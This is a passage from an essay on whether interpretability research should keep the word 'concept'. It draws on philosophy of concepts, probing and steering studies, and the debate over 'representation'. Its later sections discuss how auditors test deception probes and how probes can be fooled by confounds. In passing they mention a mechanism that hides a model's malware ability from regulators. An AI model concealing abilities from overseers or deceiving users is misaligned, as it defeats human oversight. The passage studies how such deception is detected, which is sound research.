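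Activations change with context. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran their probes on stories, one word at a time. Each story had 32 sentences, and only the two that linked its paragraphs fitted the concept. In an example from Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 when the text implied ambition and fell below it when the text moved on. This is not evidence against default retrieval, because Machery's claim is about what comes to mind while a person is thinking about something, such as dogs, and a person who stops reading about dogs also stops thinking about them.

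Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the claim in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They showed the language model LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with their matching words, then asked it for the words that matched other descriptions. The model gave the exact word 79.5 percent of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5 percent of the time with 24. The researchers also measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of concepts, and compared these similarities across prompts. The similarities from prompts with 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with those from prompts with one example, and 0.97 with those from prompts with 24.

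Xu and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a context-independent structure. But these prompts all set the same task and differed only in their examples, so the result has the same weakness as Machery's evidence from people who repeat a rating task. The stable structure was also a pattern of similarities, and dogs could remain closer to wolves than to teapots whether the model had retrieved what dogs look like or how they behave. To test Machery's claim, we would need to know which information about dogs the model retrieved.

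Barsalou's experiment on skunks suggests a better test, though it would need a measure other than reaction time, because an ordinary language model puts every token through the same layers, however easy the question is. Researchers could check whether the activations at the word "skunk" contain information about its smell, and whether removing that information changes the model's later answers about smell. If both were true in thousands of sentences on unrelated subjects, the smell would be part of the model's default knowledge of skunks. Machery's hypothesis would require the same result for a skunk's typical properties, facts about particular skunks and causal knowledge about skunks.

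### Connection and Coordination as experiments

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a set of tests for networks, each based on a different aspect of Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. Machery's criteria, Connection and Coordination, could be turned into tests in a similar way. The designs below are illustrations, not a published protocol.

A researcher would first have to find two parts of a network that each represent dogs. For Freiesleben, a part represents a concept only if it becomes active when the network encounters instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Yetman also wants a representation to support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. A part that helped a model answer only one wording of a question about dogs would not meet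 this condition. Neither account rules out several parts of a network each representing dogs.

Suppose the researcher has found one part of the model that carries knowledge of what dogs are typically like and another that carries causal knowledge, for example that dogs have dogs for parents. The two bodies of knowledge are connected if using one makes it easier to use the other. To test this, she gives the model a description of a dog that doesn't include the word "dog", strengthens the first part, and asks a question about the animal's ancestry. As a control, she makes an equally large change to a part unrelated to dogs. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after the first change but only to 0.61 after the control, the two are connected. If neither change makes any difference, she has some evidence for two concepts. She would need questions that the model often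 gets wrong, because an answer with a probability of 0.99 leaves almost no room for improvement.

For Coordination, she needs a case where the two parts lead to different answers, such as the dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon. Strengthening the part for typical features might make the model answer "raccoon", and strengthening the causal part might make it answer "dog". She also has to find out whether one judgment corrects the other, because conflict alone isn't enough. If the model still answers "dog" when the part for typical features is much stronger than usual, its causal knowledge has priority, and by Machery's test the two parts can belong to one concept. If the answer follows whichever part she has strengthened more, neither has priority.

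This is still only a substitute for Machery's test, which depends on what a person would accept as authoritative. The researcher could ask the model whether it would withdraw its answer. But training may have made a chat model likely to back down whenever a user questions it, so she would need to compare how often it withdraws these answers with how often it withdraws correct answers about ordinary dogs, where its knowledge doesn't conflict.

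### Evidence for more than one route

An experiment from 2022 comes closest to comparing exemplars with another kind of knowledge. Suppose someone learns that red circles and red squares are "daxes" and that blue squares are "wugs", and then sees a blue circle. If she follows the simplest rule, that colour decides the name, she should call it a wug. If she compares it with the examples, she should give each answer about half the time, because it is as similar to a red circle as to a blue square.

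In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave an abstract version of this problem to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer that had learned the labels during training, and so stored them in its weights, always followed the rule. When the labelled examples appeared only in the prompt, a transformer trained to learn from prompts gave the two answers equally often, as if it were comparing the new item with each example.

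Chan and colleagues trained separate networks for the two conditions, so their result doesn't show that a single network had two kinds of concept, rules and exemplars. The exemplars were also in the prompt, not in the weights. Like a person who compares a dog with a photograph in her hand, a network that compares an item with its prompt isn't using an exemplar from long-term memory.

The test doesn't separate rules from prototypes either. The average dax is red and halfway between a circle and a square. If we count a difference in colour or shape as 1, a blue circle differs from this average by 1 in colour and 0.5 in shape, a total of 1.5. It differs from the wug prototype, a blue square, by only 1, in shape. A network that used prototypes would therefore also call it a wug.

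Chan and colleagues then tried language models, using words for colours and shapes and made-up words as labels. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, partly followed the rule even though the examples were only in the prompt. A model with 1 billion parameters behaved almost exactly as if it were comparing examples. Small transformers also learned to follow rules from the prompt when their training required it. How a network generalizes therefore depends on its size and training, as well as on whether the information is in its weights or in the prompt. The researchers didn't test what the language models had stored in their weights, because that would have required controlling the training data.

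*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tracks how networks' strategies change during training. The networks predicted sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorize the processes and infer which one produced a sequence, or it can generalize by estimating the probability of each next state from the sequence itself. Either strategy can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another, which gives four combinations. The study compared the networks' predictions with an ideal version of each. When the number of processes was intermediate, a network could generalize for a while and later move towards memorizing. So a network can perform the same task in two ways at different stages of training, whereas Machery thinks an adult has several ways available at once.

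In some prompts, Xu and colleagues paired the description they were going to ask about with a wrong answer, such as a random string. When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B repeated the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead. The information in the prompt and the information in the trained model's weights favoured different answers, and the other examples affected which one the model gave. But a false label for one description isn't an exemplar, a prototype or a theory, so this isn't a conflict between the kinds of concept Machery distinguishes.

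The best evidence for separate routes comes from work on copying. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some of them, called induction heads, help a model repeat text by finding where a similar passage appeared earlier and making the token that came next more likely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type, concept induction heads, which copy whole words, including words of several tokens. It reports that these heads are responsible for tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating words. The first type, token-level heads, is vital for copying nonsense. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

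This resembles Machery's picture in that two processes inside one network contribute to the same task, and one continues when the other is gone. The result is also close to the double dissociation that he couldn't find for prototypes and exemplars in people. But Feucht and colleagues found one route for a text's wording and another for its meaning. A prototype, an exemplar and a theory of dogs would all seem to be part of meaning, so we can't tell from these results whether a model's knowledge of dogs divides any further.

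None of these experiments found a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory of the same category in a network's weights. Testing simple artificial categories may not be enough to find them. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, cite a study by Ruairidh Battleday and colleagues, who collected over 500,000 human judgments about 10,000 natural images. Exemplar models' advantage on complicated artificial categories did not carry over to these images. Researchers would need categories as varied as real dogs to compare prototypes and exemplars in a network.

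### A program with several kinds of concept

A computer program can have several kinds of concept if someone builds it that way. *Dual PECCS* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2016) describes a program based on the heterogeneity hypothesis, for which it cites Machery's book. The program looks things up in a knowledge base and is not a neural network that learned its concepts from data. The knowledge base holds up to three kinds of information about a category. For tigers, these are a prototype with yellow fur and black stripes, exemplars such as a white tiger, and facts that hold of all tigers, such as being mammals.

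They call the program's concepts heterogeneous proxytypes. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had used "proxytype" for stored knowledge that a person brings into working memory to stand in for a category, and he mainly had prototypes in mind. Lieto and colleagues allow a proxytype to be an exemplar or another kind of representation as well. Given a short description, the program works as follows:

1. It compares the description with its exemplars and chooses the closest one if that is similar enough.
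2. If no exemplar is similar enough, it also looks at the prototypes and chooses whichever exemplar or prototype is closest.
3. It checks the choice against a separate database of facts. If the two are inconsistent, it tries the next candidate.

Given "the very big fish that eats plankton", the program first chooses the whale. The database rules this out because whales are mammals, and the program moves on to the whale shark.

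The researchers tested the program on 112 simple riddles, half calling for a prototype and half for an exemplar. "The big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes" should lead to the prototype of a tiger, while the same riddle with white fur should lead to the white tiger, an exemplar. The expected answers came from experiments with volunteers. In one version of the test, the researchers encoded the riddles by hand, and in the other, the program had to extract the information from the text.

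| Input | Right concept | Right representation, when the concept was right |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded by hand | 100 of 112 (89.3%) | 79 of 100 (79.0%) |
| Text | 87 of 112 (77.7%) | 62 of 87 (71.3%) |

With riddles encoded by hand, the program got both the concept and the representation right for 79 of 112 riddles, or about 71 percent. It did worst at choosing between kinds of knowledge. In all 21 cases where it found the right concept but the wrong representation, it returned an exemplar when people had used a prototype. These were 37.5 percent of the 56 riddles that called for a prototype. For "the animal that eats bananas", people thought of monkeys in general, but the program returned the roloway monkey, a particular species. It made this mistake because its first step gives exemplars priority.

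The design departs from Machery's theory in ways that bear on the debate about people. The program represents prototypes and exemplars as points in the same space and measures how similar each is to the description. This is much like Virtel and Piccinini's suggestion that a single process could use both kinds of knowledge. Lieto and colleagues also think that people activate only knowledge relevant to the context, so one can evidently accept that there are several kinds of concept without accepting default retrieval.

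In the program, a prototype and an exemplar count as concepts of the same thing because the builders gave them the same identification number, taken from WordNet, a database of English words and their senses. A trained network has no such numbers, so a researcher who finds two representations in it has to show that both are about the same thing, such as dogs.

The program had no theories of the default kind, though theories are the type of concept for which Machery has the best evidence of a separate process. Lieto (2019), in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, points out this gap and proposes a procedure called DELTA to fill it. If the description doesn't fit the theory that goes with the closest prototype, the theory can overrule the prototype, so that a dog made to look like a raccoon is still classified as a dog. Lieto takes for granted the component that would represent the causal knowledge.

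Bennett and Gobet criticize a related model, which Lieto and others built into a general architecture for simulating the mind, because it depends on dictionaries that people wrote. If nobody had recorded that dogs can sleep under things, the model couldn't use a sentence about an animal asleep under a radiator to identify a dog. They ask whether the identification comes mostly from the model or from the people who wrote the dictionary. The criticism applies to heterogeneity too, because the program has prototypes and exemplars only because its builders put them there. It can show that such a design is workable, but not that a network would develop one through training.

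### Natural kinds and useful tools

Even if a trained network held several concepts of dogs, Machery would still have to show that they have little in common. His argument about people relies partly on differences in how they acquire each kind of concept. A language model learns most of what its weights contain by the same procedure, predicting the next token, and stores it all as numbers. This removes some of the obvious differences, but the concepts could still have little in common, because one procedure can produce very different mechanisms.

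Machery's standard for scientific terms fits some interpretability research well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Researchers who think of features this way want to discover units that really exist in networks and to generalize about them. There is some evidence that findings can carry over from one network to another. Xu and colleagues tested 67 language models and found that those that gave the right word more than 70 percent of the time organized concepts in similar ways, while those below 50 percent differed more. But a similarity between two models' concepts of dogs doesn't show that different kinds of concept resemble each other within either model.

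Other researchers choose a notion of "concept" for practical purposes. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, 2023) reviewed nine papers that linked networks' internal representations to concepts people understand. They found it unclear whether the goal was to understand the network or to give people explanations they could act on. In medicine, one of the main aims was to match a network's representations to the concepts doctors already use, so that doctors could trust its decisions. For that purpose, a dermatologist has to recognize the concept and the network has to rely on it. The concept doesn't also need to belong to a natural kind, just as "weed" is a useful word for gardeners although weeds have little in common botanically.

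Psychologists also have to study the concepts people already have, while the designer of a concept bottleneck model can choose to give it a concept of floppy ears. If the network then has two representations of dogs, one in the bottleneck and one in an earlier layer, this may reflect the designer's plan more than how networks learn categories.

These differences weaken the case for elimination but don't defeat it. Control and communication can count among the benefits that Machery would weigh against the drawbacks of keeping a term. But most of these benefits come from particular tools, not from the general word "concept". A probe that warns people when a model is processing text about ambition is equally useful whether or not they call what it detects a concept.

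"Representation" has a similar problem. According to Yetman, machine learning researchers use the word so freely that it no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind. He proposes keeping the word but setting stricter conditions for its use, including that the state carries information about something and plays a causal role in behaviour related to that thing. Machery's choice between keeping a loose word and eliminating it leaves out this option. A stricter definition works only if it picks out things with enough in common, which Machery doubts in the case of "concept".

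In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed "propositional interpretability", which gives researchers a reason to keep a different notion of concept, whatever they decide about prototypes and theories. He asks them to identify which propositions, such as that the dog bit the man, a system believes, doubts or wants to be true. Researchers could find that the directions for "dog", "man" and "bite" are all active without learning who bit whom, or whether the system treats the bite as a fact or as something to prevent.

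To attribute an attitude about dogs to a system, we have to suppose that it can represent dogs in a way it can also use in other thoughts about them. This is close to the philosophers' notion of a concept, which Machery did not argue against. Even if he is right that a network's knowledge of dogs comes in several different kinds, a researcher who wants to know what the network believes about dogs would still need to explain why all of that knowledge is about dogs.

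## Would several named notions serve interpretability better?

Interpretability researchers have to decide whether and how to use the word "concept" before anyone settles what a concept is. They could replace it with "probe direction", "latent" or "causal variable". They could keep it but always say which notion they mean. Or they could go on using it loosely while they learn more about networks. Neuroscientists face the same choice over "representation", and two philosophers have tested how scientists apply that word.

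### The dispute over "representation"

Neuroscientists often say that activity in part of the brain represents a face or a sound. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tried to find out what neuroscientists mean by this. They described imaginary experiments and asked people whether they would use the word "represents" for the results, rather than asking them to define it. The survey was completed by 736 people, and the analysis covers 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

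In each scenario, researchers record activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain known for its role in recognizing faces, while volunteers look at pictures. Participants said how far they agreed with six descriptions of this activity. Some imply that it stands for something: it "represents" faces, is "about" them or "identifies" them. Others say only that it "responds to" faces, "processes" them or "carries information about" them. The scenarios varied in ways that might affect the answers:

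- The recording came from a single neuron or from the whole area.
- The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well.
- Participants did or didn't learn that a wider network uses the area's response.
- The area normally responded to faces but once responded to a house, and participants said whether it had made a mistake.

A very large majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged a particular case, a brain area's response to faces, their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers also clustered around the middle. They were more willing to say that the area responds to faces or carries information about them. It made very little difference whether the recording came from one neuron or the whole area. Learning that a wider network uses the response had no detectable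 effect on their answers about "represents". Psychologists were more willing to use the word when the area responded only to faces, but there was no clear effect for neuroscientists.

Neuroscientists and psychologists were also reluctant to say that the area had misrepresented the house. This worries Favela and Machery because philosophers generally agree that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. A map, for example, can show a road that isn't there. Scientists who leave no room for misrepresentation may be treating representations as mere signs, like smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it.

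People can hesitate for other reasons, though. A neuroscientist may know exactly what a representation is but want more data than a short description provides. In the comments on *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*, a later blog summary, Favela and Machery accept that they can't rule this out for the question about mistakes. They also count the lack of AI researchers in their sample as a limitation, so the results bear on interpretability only by analogy.

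If the notion of representation is as imprecise as it seems, Favela and Machery think it may be causing disputes that nobody can resolve. For example, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people retrieve a concept. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concept, while others think it merely accompanies the representation. More brain scans won't help unless the two sides agree on what would make the activity a representation.

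In the survey paper, Favela and Machery consider reforming or eliminating the notion of representation and stay neutral between the two, which is more cautious than Machery's advice about "concept". In the later summary, they doubt that either would work. Philosophers have little influence on how neuroscientists talk, and "representation" is so widespread that its opponents would need an alternative that scientists accept just as widely. They therefore add a third option, which is to keep the word and accept that it is imprecise. Biologists still use "gene" although its meaning is unclear, perhaps partly because a more precise word would not work across so many disciplines.

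### Can an imprecise word be useful?

In a commentary with the same title as the survey paper, Andrew Richmond (2023) objects that the survey tested only whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Scientists also use concepts for other purposes. Some study misinformation as if it were a virus, and others use fluid mechanics to model traffic. Models of fluids matter to the traffic researchers because they help to describe traffic, so asking whether traffic really is a fluid would reveal little about their research. Richmond says that the usefulness of "representation" likewise depends on what scientists can do with it, which the survey didn't measure, and he doesn't claim that the concept is useful.

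The exchange has continued into 2026. *Experimental philosophy of science*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, lists other uses for concepts, such as directing attention, suggesting questions and helping researchers in different fields follow each other's work. It proposes testing these uses experimentally, for example by giving two groups of scientists the same task, prompting each group to think about it with a different concept, and comparing the results. Tania Lombrozo did something similar with members of the public in 2010. They judged causal responsibility differently depending on whether they had read about what the parts of a simple system were for or about how the system worked.

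Richmond is right that a word can be useful even if people can't say exactly what it applies to. But his examples are unusually unlikely to mislead, because traffic researchers know that traffic isn't a fluid. When a paper says that a network has a concept of deception, the claim is usually literal, and readers will draw conclusions from it.

Others defend the imprecision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that neuroscientists can't yet make "representation" precise because they don't know what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like. Cells in the retina, for example, respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say these cells represent light, not pressure, because light is what matters for vision. In much of the brain, they don't yet know which properties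 matter, so a strict definition might lead them to abandon research that would have worked. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still object when people use the word only for professional gain, or without trying to explain how the brain perceives, remembers or decides.

One reader replied that scientists can't recognize success if they haven't said what success would be. That standard is too strict, since scientists can recognize a good explanation by its predictions without having described it in advance. The reader also argued that "representation" is mistaken rather than imprecise, because no amount of data about neurons firing can show what the firing means. That objection would apply to any attempt to say what brain activity is about, however carefully scientists defined their terms.

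Interpretability researchers don't know whether networks store most of what they learn along straight directions, on curved surfaces or in some other way, so it would be risky to fix a general definition of "concept" now. But a researcher who has trained a probe can say so, even if nobody knows what a concept is. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's argument is a good reason to leave "concept" without a general definition for now, but it doesn't justify describing a particular result vaguely.

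### What each policy would cost

Machery's rule is that scientists should drop a term that names no natural kind unless keeping it has clear benefits. Interpretability researchers could follow this rule more easily than psychologists, because they already have precise replacements. "A linear probe at layer 12 predicts the label" is clearer than "layer 12 contains the concept", and it doesn't encourage a search for what all concepts have in common. Williams and colleagues describe a related search that may be wasted, for the one true set of parts in a network. Researchers assume this set exists, so they worry when dictionaries of different sizes divide the network differently. If one division is better for controlling a model's outputs and another for detecting deception, the disagreement may not need to be resolved.

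A shared word helps researchers notice when they are working on the same problem. People who study bottleneck models, probes and dictionaries all write about concepts, which makes it easier for them to find each other's work and compare methods. If each method had its own vocabulary, they might miss these connections, and outsiders would have more jargon to learn.

Dropping the word "concept" also might not prevent exaggerated claims, because much of the exaggeration comes from verbs such as "encodes" and "represents". In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that 53.5 percent could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. In 12 percent, the researchers had only observed the network but used a phrase such as "the model encodes X", which can imply that X plays a particular role in its computation. Claims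 outside the abstract were just as likely to be exaggerated, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

These figures are rough. Language models did most of the classification, and their labels matched only moderately. The classification also didn't distinguish a cautious "may encode" from a plain "encodes". The share falls to 47 percent if phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", don't count as exaggeration. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to take the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. But it does suggest that researchers who banned "concept" could still mislead people in the same way by writing that a model "encodes deception".

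Keeping the word "concept" and saying which notion is meant is more likely to prevent this. A reader who sees "a concept in the sense of a direction that a probe can read" has less reason to assume that the model uses that direction. Researchers can also ask when two notions coincide. Park and colleagues did this in their theorem about probing and steering, which they could prove only after separating the two notions.

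The main drawback of using several named notions is that qualifications are easy to lose. A careful phrase in a paper's results may become "the model's concept of deception" in the abstract, and then in a newspaper or policy document. Researchers would also have to agree on names for the notions and revise the list as they invent new methods.

Using the word "concept" loosely takes the least effort and leaves room for discoveries that don't fit any existing notion, but it also lets claims change meaning without anyone noticing. One researcher might report that a probe can detect a concept of deception, a second might cite this as evidence that the model has the concept, and a third might conclude that removing it would make the model honest, all without writing anything obviously false.

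Researchers can combine these policies. Using "concept" loosely does little harm in the title of a conference session or in a question about what networks learn, but researchers should say which notion they mean when they report a result. This would keep most of the benefits of the loose word, although it wouldn't stop other people from dropping the qualifications later.

### Stating what a study can establish

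Joshi and colleagues have the most developed proposal for how to report such results. They ask researchers to state three things:

- **The estimand:** the quantity they want to measure.
- **The intervention class:** the kinds of change to the network that the researchers make, or would have to make, to measure it.
- **The equivalence class:** all the hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart.

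They illustrate the first two with refusal. A successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer. If a researcher alters the activations and the model refuses more often, she can say that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't yet say that she has found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It is a separate question whether different activations would have turned a particular harmful answer into a refusal.

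The equivalence class matters even when a probe is perfectly accurate. An honesty probe may have learned to detect formality if all its honest examples were formal and all its dishonest ones casual, just as a probe for stripes may have learned to detect fabric. Testing the honesty probe on casual honest statements and formal dishonest ones would show which property it detects. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend naming the set of examples along with the label, because the same direction might fit a different label in another set.

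Researchers don't always need to rule out every alternative. To sort inputs into two groups, they only need to recover the activations in a form that a flat boundary can still divide. To steer a model, they may only need to isolate the part of activation space that holds a group of related concepts. To edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others, they need to identify individual elements.

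Joshi and colleagues discuss an objection from Neel Nanda and others, who favour judging methods by how well they do on a practical test, chosen because success on it would help with the final goal. On this view, if a probe catches deceptive answers, there is little reason to worry about what it has identified. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations on which the method would fail elsewhere. A probe that relies on formality to spot deception could pass the test and then miss a formal lie. This is a good answer when a lot depends on how a method handles new cases, but a researcher exploring a network may reasonably start with whatever works. Joshi and colleagues haven't yet shown that following their recommendations would predict failures, which they leave to future work.

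Joshi and colleagues' proposal limits what a researcher can conclude when she uses the word "concept", but it doesn't replace the word. Researchers could report most results without it by describing the labels, the activations and the effect of each change. But they would still need to decide which examples to label "honest", and whether two studies of honesty were about the same thing. The proposal's own formulas include a symbol for the concept whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Joshi and colleagues could call this a "property" instead, but their formulas would still need a symbol for it.

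### "The model has a concept of deception"

Suppose an auditor, someone who checks a model's safety before its release, reads this sentence in a developer's report. It could mean any of the following:

1. A probe can read deception from the model's activations.
2. Altering some part of the activations changes how often the model deceives people.
3. Deception is a variable in the model's computation.
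4. Something in the model matches what people mean by deception.

To show that deception is **readable by a probe**, a developer needs deceptive and honest answers that don't differ in some other obvious way, such as length or formality. The probe should work on subjects that were not in its training data and do much better than a similar probe trained on random labels. If its accuracy falls to chance when the subject changes, deception is not readable in answers on the new subjects, at least by that kind of probe. The developer should also test the probe on honest answers *about* deception, such as a summary of a novel about a swindler, because it may have learned to detect deception as a topic.

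If the probe passes, the auditor can recommend it as an alarm for answers like the ones in the tests. She can't conclude that the model uses the information the probe reads, or that an unflagged answer is honest. She also has to consider how rare deception is. Suppose 100 answers in 100,000 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1 percent of honest answers. There would be 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of flagged answers would be deceptive.

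**Changes behaviour when altered.** The developer should show that deceptive answers become more or less common as the change gets stronger, and that equally large random changes don't have the same effect. The model should also remain fluent and keep its other abilities. If deception falls only because the model can no longer answer questions properly, the developer hasn't found a way to control deception specifically.

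A good result would show the auditor that the developer can influence deception under the tested conditions, but not that the model normally uses this direction in its activations to deceive people. The change might make the model more cautious in general, or the model might have another way to produce the same deceptive answers, so the auditor shouldn't assume that a model is safe because the developer has suppressed one direction.

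**A variable in the computation.** The developer now has to propose a causal model and test it by swapping activations. Suppose the model's answer depends on stored facts and on whether it is set to mislead the user. In one run, it is set to mislead and answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France. In another, it is not set to mislead and is about to answer "Rome" for the capital of Italy. The developer copies the activations that supposedly carry the setting from the first run into the second. The model should now give a wrong answer about Italy, such as "Milan". If it still answers "Rome", the causal model has failed the test. If it answers "Lyon", the activations carry a particular false answer rather than a general setting to mislead.

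If swaps work in both directions and on many subjects, the auditor has good reason to think she is monitoring something the model uses, but she can't assume it is the only such part. Joshi and colleagues would add that success across many pairs doesn't establish why the model gave one particular answer, because that also requires an account of what stays fixed when the part changes. Even when researchers rerun a network on the same prompt with a single change, they can directly change only activations, and the new activations may differ in more than whether the model is set to mislead.

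**What people mean by deception.** According to Williams and colleagues, philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, whereas lying means stating something one doesn't believe. A footballer can deceive an opponent with a feint and say nothing, and a novelist can write false sentences without deceiving anyone. To show that the candidate matches deception, the developer should test it on mistakes, jokes, fiction, role play and true answers that mislead by omission. If it is active for fiction and inactive for misleading omissions, "deception" is the wrong name, even if the swaps worked perfectly.

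The definition also requires an intention, and researchers disagree about whether models have intentions or beliefs. One response is to count a model as deceptive whenever its answers predictably mislead people. An auditor can check this from the model's behaviour, but the claim is then no longer about the model's internal states. To find out whether the model is *trying* to mislead, she needs evidence of something that works like a goal and something that works like a belief. Williams and colleagues report a suggestion by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein that states in a model can meet the requirements for belief to varying degrees, so the answer may not be yes or no.

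Even a good match doesn't tell the auditor what the developer should remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that conceal information: one hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators, one withholds public figures' home addresses, and one withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. They would remove the first and keep the other two. An auditor who knew only that the model had "a concept of deception", in any of these senses, couldn't tell which mechanism she had found.
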